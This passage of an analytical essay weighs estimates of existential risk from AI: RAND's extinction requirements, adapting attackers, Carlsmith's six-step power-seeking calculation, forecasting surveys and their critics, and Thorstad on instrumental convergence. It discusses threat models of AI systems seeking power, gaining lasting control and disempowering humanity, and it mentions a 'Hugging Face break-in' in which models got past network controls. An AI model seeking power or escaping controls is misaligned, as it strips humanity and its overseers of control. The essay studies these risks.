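The point about time is good, because RAND's arithmetic applies to a campaign that has to succeed while the society around the machines is collapsing, and a system securely in charge would face no such deadline. The Rotterdam ratio is much less convincing, because it is based on the deaths from one air raid and leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and was threatening to bomb other cities. An AI system would need something that frightened people as much.

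The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest, because much of lasting control would consist of meeting RAND's second and fourth requirements. The Observatory explains what a system could do after meeting them but doesn't show that a system could meet them. Even with lasting control, extinction wouldn't be certain, because the system would still need a reason to kill people who could no longer stop it.

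### Opponents that adapt

*Extinction of the human species* sets out what any catastrophe would have to do to cause extinction: kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, leave the survivors unable to support themselves or have children, and defeat our ability to learn about the threat and respond. An accident is very hard to imagine meeting all these conditions, partly because it doesn't adapt to our defences. A gas cloud, for example, doesn't change course because people shut their windows, so an analyst can estimate the release and the mitigation separately.

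*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts such AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't "*trying* to not get cleaned up". An intelligent opponent can study the defences and choose a method that avoids them. The share of harm that mitigation prevents then depends on the opponent's choice, and is probably lower than the share measured in past accidents. The Sociable quotes RAND's remark that a capable adversary might combine several methods, in which case no single one would have to kill everybody.

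The protection from dispersion isn't reliably constant either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe leaves 100 isolated communities, each with an even chance of dying out. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 100 die out is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Now suppose that an opponent returns once a year for ten years, and that each time every remaining community has an even chance of being destroyed. Each community then has a 1-in-1,024 chance of surviving the ten years, and there is about a 91% chance that none survives.

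People also adapt. If the survivors get better at hiding, so that each community's risk of being wiped out halves every year from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, each community has a 29% chance of lasting ten years. The chance of losing all 100 is then below one in 100 trillion. The result depends almost entirely on which side learns faster, so an analyst who uses a fixed survival rate has assumed the result.

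More evidence could narrow this down. RAND's fourth requirement is partly an engineering question about how long power stations, data centres and chip factories would run with nobody to repair them. The Sociable reports RAND's judgement that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. General-purpose robots would weaken that argument, and the Observatory thinks they may not be far off. Researchers could also run exercises in which attackers and defenders both revise their plans, since a test against a fixed defence can't measure adaptation. It would also help to know whether AI systems keep pursuing an objective for months when people try to correct them.

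In the Hugging Face break-in, models got past the controls on computer networks, but operating in the physical world without people would be much harder.

Campaigns to eradicate diseases and pests are a rough precedent for the final stage. No natural process had eliminated smallpox in thousands of years, but health workers did it by tracing the last cases. People have also cleared rats from hundreds of islands but never from a continent, despite being far more intelligent than rats. Since neither smallpox nor rats could plan, these cases don't show how people would fare against a similar campaign.

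### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation for the second question is the one Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion; they make plans and carry them out; and they understand, with reasonable accuracy, what they could gain by having power over people.

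Each probability in the table is the chance of that step if all the earlier steps have come true. The probabilities are Carlsmith's own judgements for the period up to 2070.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
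| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. People could survive such an event, so his 5% isn't a probability of extinction, and RAND's finding that killing everyone is hard doesn't refute it. To estimate the risk of extinction by this route, an analyst would have to multiply his figure by the chance that people die out after losing power. If that chance were 50%, the risk would be about 2.6%, which is half of his unrounded 5.1%.

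The total is sensitive to small changes in the steps. Raising each of the first five steps by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%, an almost sevenfold difference. Yet few people could justify choosing 40% over 50% for a question like step 3. Changes to the low probabilities matter most, because adding ten points to a 40% step raises the total by a quarter, while adding ten points to an 80% step raises it by an eighth.

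Carlsmith ran the same sort of test with low and high values for every step and got estimates from about 1% to 40%. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

### How such a product comes out too low

The multiplication covers only catastrophes that pass through all six steps. Carlsmith notes that someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system lacking one of the three properties might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He entirely excludes scenarios in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. If the omitted routes to catastrophe together had an independent 3% chance, the total would be 1 − (0.949 × 0.97), or about 8%.

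Judging the conditions correctly is harder than it looks. Suppose there is an even chance that these systems turn out to be hard to control, in which case steps 3, 4 and 5 each have a probability of 80%. If control turns out to be easy, each has a probability of 10%. Averaged over both possibilities, each step has a 45% chance, and an analyst who multiplies the averages gets:

45% × 45% × 45% = 9%

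The correct figure is half of 0.8³ plus half of 0.1³, or about 26%. If step 3 has happened, control is probably hard, so the probability of step 4 should rise to 72%, and that of step 5, once step 4 has also happened, to 79%. Carlsmith acknowledges that it is difficult to imagine properly that the earlier steps have happened, and that people who fail to do so will treat the steps as more independent than they are.

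The estimate can also depend on how many steps the argument is divided into. Someone who gives every step 80% because they are reluctant to go higher will get 33% from five steps and 11% from ten. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps and again got about 5%, but he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so this is hardly an independent check. Using fewer steps can also mislead, because it can hide how many things have to happen.

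*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to Carlsmith's framing. Carlsmith asks how a catastrophe would come about, while the reviewer would start from what people must do to make catastrophe extremely unlikely. If that takes four successes, each with an 80% chance, the chance of achieving all four is 41%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who raised a similar concern, put the risk by 2070 above 77%. Which framing is better depends on how disaster would happen. If one failure is enough, the analyst should multiply the chances of success. If disaster needs a series of failures and people can recover after any of them, Carlsmith's framing is more accurate.

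Carlsmith also has doubts in the other direction. His scenario feels to him like a very specific vision of the future, and such visions are usually wrong. He adds that he discusses it mostly with friends and colleagues who already worry about AI.

### What the surveys asked

The most elaborate forecasting exercise on this subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Experts and superforecasters spent months giving estimates and trying to change one another's minds, but few succeeded.

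*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the tournament's definition of a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The other large source of figures is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which worded questions differently for different groups of respondents.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
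| Tournament experts | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2% |
| Tournament experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | The same | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | People's inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% |

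A newspaper could report any of these figures as "the risk from AI", and the largest is more than thirty times the smallest. The last two rows are also inconsistent with each other. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be the more probable of the two, yet the researchers who read the narrower question gave the higher answer. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to picture. The survey's median was also 5% for a version that asked only about the next hundred years, although the outcome should be less likely in that period than over all future time.

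Experts disagree more than the medians suggest. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one respondent thinks the disempowerment and extinction of humanity could be more likely than not, whether it happens suddenly or through a gradual loss of influence. The researcher Ben Garfinkel puts the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.4%, and still thinks the risk justifies major efforts to understand and reduce it.

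The tournament and the survey both took place before the AI systems of 2026 and much of the present evidence existed, so they can't show how that evidence has changed opinion.

### Forecasts without a track record

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on any of these numbers. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a tested theory or her own track record. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no tested theory of it. Tournament participants gave mostly speculative reasons, such as that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

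The remaining option is the forecaster's record, which Narayanan and Kapoor think can't help either. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. To be 95% sure that the first gets the better score, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore enormously overstate the probability of rare dangers without anyone noticing.

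These numbers depend heavily on the setup, in which only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1% and the forecasters get different events, which adds a lot of luck. If both answered the same questions, all about events with probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the first rule. A cruder test that also works is to count how many of the events happen. If somebody gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events and none happens, the 1% was almost certainly too high, because if it were right, the chance of that result would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.004%.

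So exaggeration of rare events can be detected in principle, but the objection still matters in practice because hardly any forecaster has a record on a thousand rare events. Even a perfect record on floods and coups might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the published figures to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. One common scoring rule sets no limit on the penalty for giving a zero to something that then happens, which encourages an unsure forecaster to report the top of her range. (If AI is also at the top of a list of threats, the selection effect described earlier pushes in the same direction.)

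A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty affects both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but they have no better data for that than the forecasters have for their estimates. Their defence is that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate behind the restriction. That principle assigns the burden of proof but is not evidence about whether the true risk is large or small.

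Another reader objected that AI risk has no unmitigated baseline. An analyst can calculate the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, but making an AI system do what its users want is an ordinary part of making a product that sells. One forecaster may say 10% and another 1% only because they expect different amounts of safety work. The reader concluded that the probabilities are useless, but forecasters could solve the problem by stating what they assume about safeguards, as the respondents to the epidemic survey did.

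### A reference-class estimate

Some people think past cases can help estimate this risk. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects several groups of events that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to, and uses the frequency of disaster in each as a starting point. Depending on how he combines them, the chance that such AI causes human extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%.

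The average depends heavily on which group he chooses. It is 6.7% for species that died out after a much more intelligent species appeared, as many large mammals did after people arrived, and 0.005% for other supposed threats to human survival that have risk estimates, such as asteroids and supernovae.

A third group consists of inventions that looked threatening at the time. None has caused human extinction, and a frequency of zero would make the risk zero, so Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical correction. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimated chance for the next is:

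0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

Counting seven threatening inventions would give about 6%, and counting 81 would give 0.6%, close to the ends of his range for this group. The result depends on how finely the history of technology is divided and on the 0.5, which comes from the correction rather than from any observed event. Freitas-Groff acknowledges this and advises readers to adjust his figures for other arguments.

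His estimates still have some use because they show that a high probability of extinction depends on the comparison with human effects on animals, and that most of the other groups don't support a 50% chance. His averages for the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control are much higher, at 16–26%. That fits the Observatory's view that control is the more likely outcome, though AI could also gain a large share of resources with people's consent.

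### How much evidence a high estimate needs

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different complaint, that the arguments for high estimates are too thin to support them. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he examines Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100. Thorstad finds that Ord lists worrying but familiar facts, which sceptical experts also accept, and gives hardly any argument for getting from them to 1 in 30. He says most imaginable events have a far smaller chance of ending humanity, so anyone who proposes a figure that high needs a strong argument for it.

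A commenter replied that biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that nobody could have observed this yet. The same is true of AI, but this argument could be used to defend an estimate of 1 in 3 just as well as one of 1 in 3,000, so the lack of observations justifies a wide range rather than a high number.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, turns to the argument behind Carlsmith's steps 3 and 4. Power is useful for almost any goal, the argument goes, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad separates three claims:

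- Power would help many kinds of agent to achieve their goals.
- Many kinds of agent will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts something like the first claim, but the catastrophe requires the third. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system with slightly wrong values might hold back in the same way. Researchers have trained systems that learned the wrong goal. One that was supposed to open chests with keys learned to collect the keys and ignore the chests. But Thorstad argues that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment that the third claim requires, and that many involve very simple systems.

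Thorstad also asked a chatbot, GPT-4o, whether it would harm people on a huge scale to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. This is weak evidence because it shows only that the model can state the moral objection, not that a system working alone on a long task would act on it. He also notes that a system with dangerous goals would have good reason to hide them. The Hugging Face break-in involved capable models, so he can no longer attribute every worrying case to simple systems. But it was nowhere near an attempt to disempower humanity, so it does not undermine his main point.

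A reader can express this dispute as changes to the probabilities in Carlsmith's table. Thorstad's argument applies to steps 3, 4 and 5, and halving all three probabilities reduces the total from 5.1% to 0.6%. Somebody who thinks that recent incidents strengthen the case for the risk, and raises each of the three by a quarter of its value, gets 10%.
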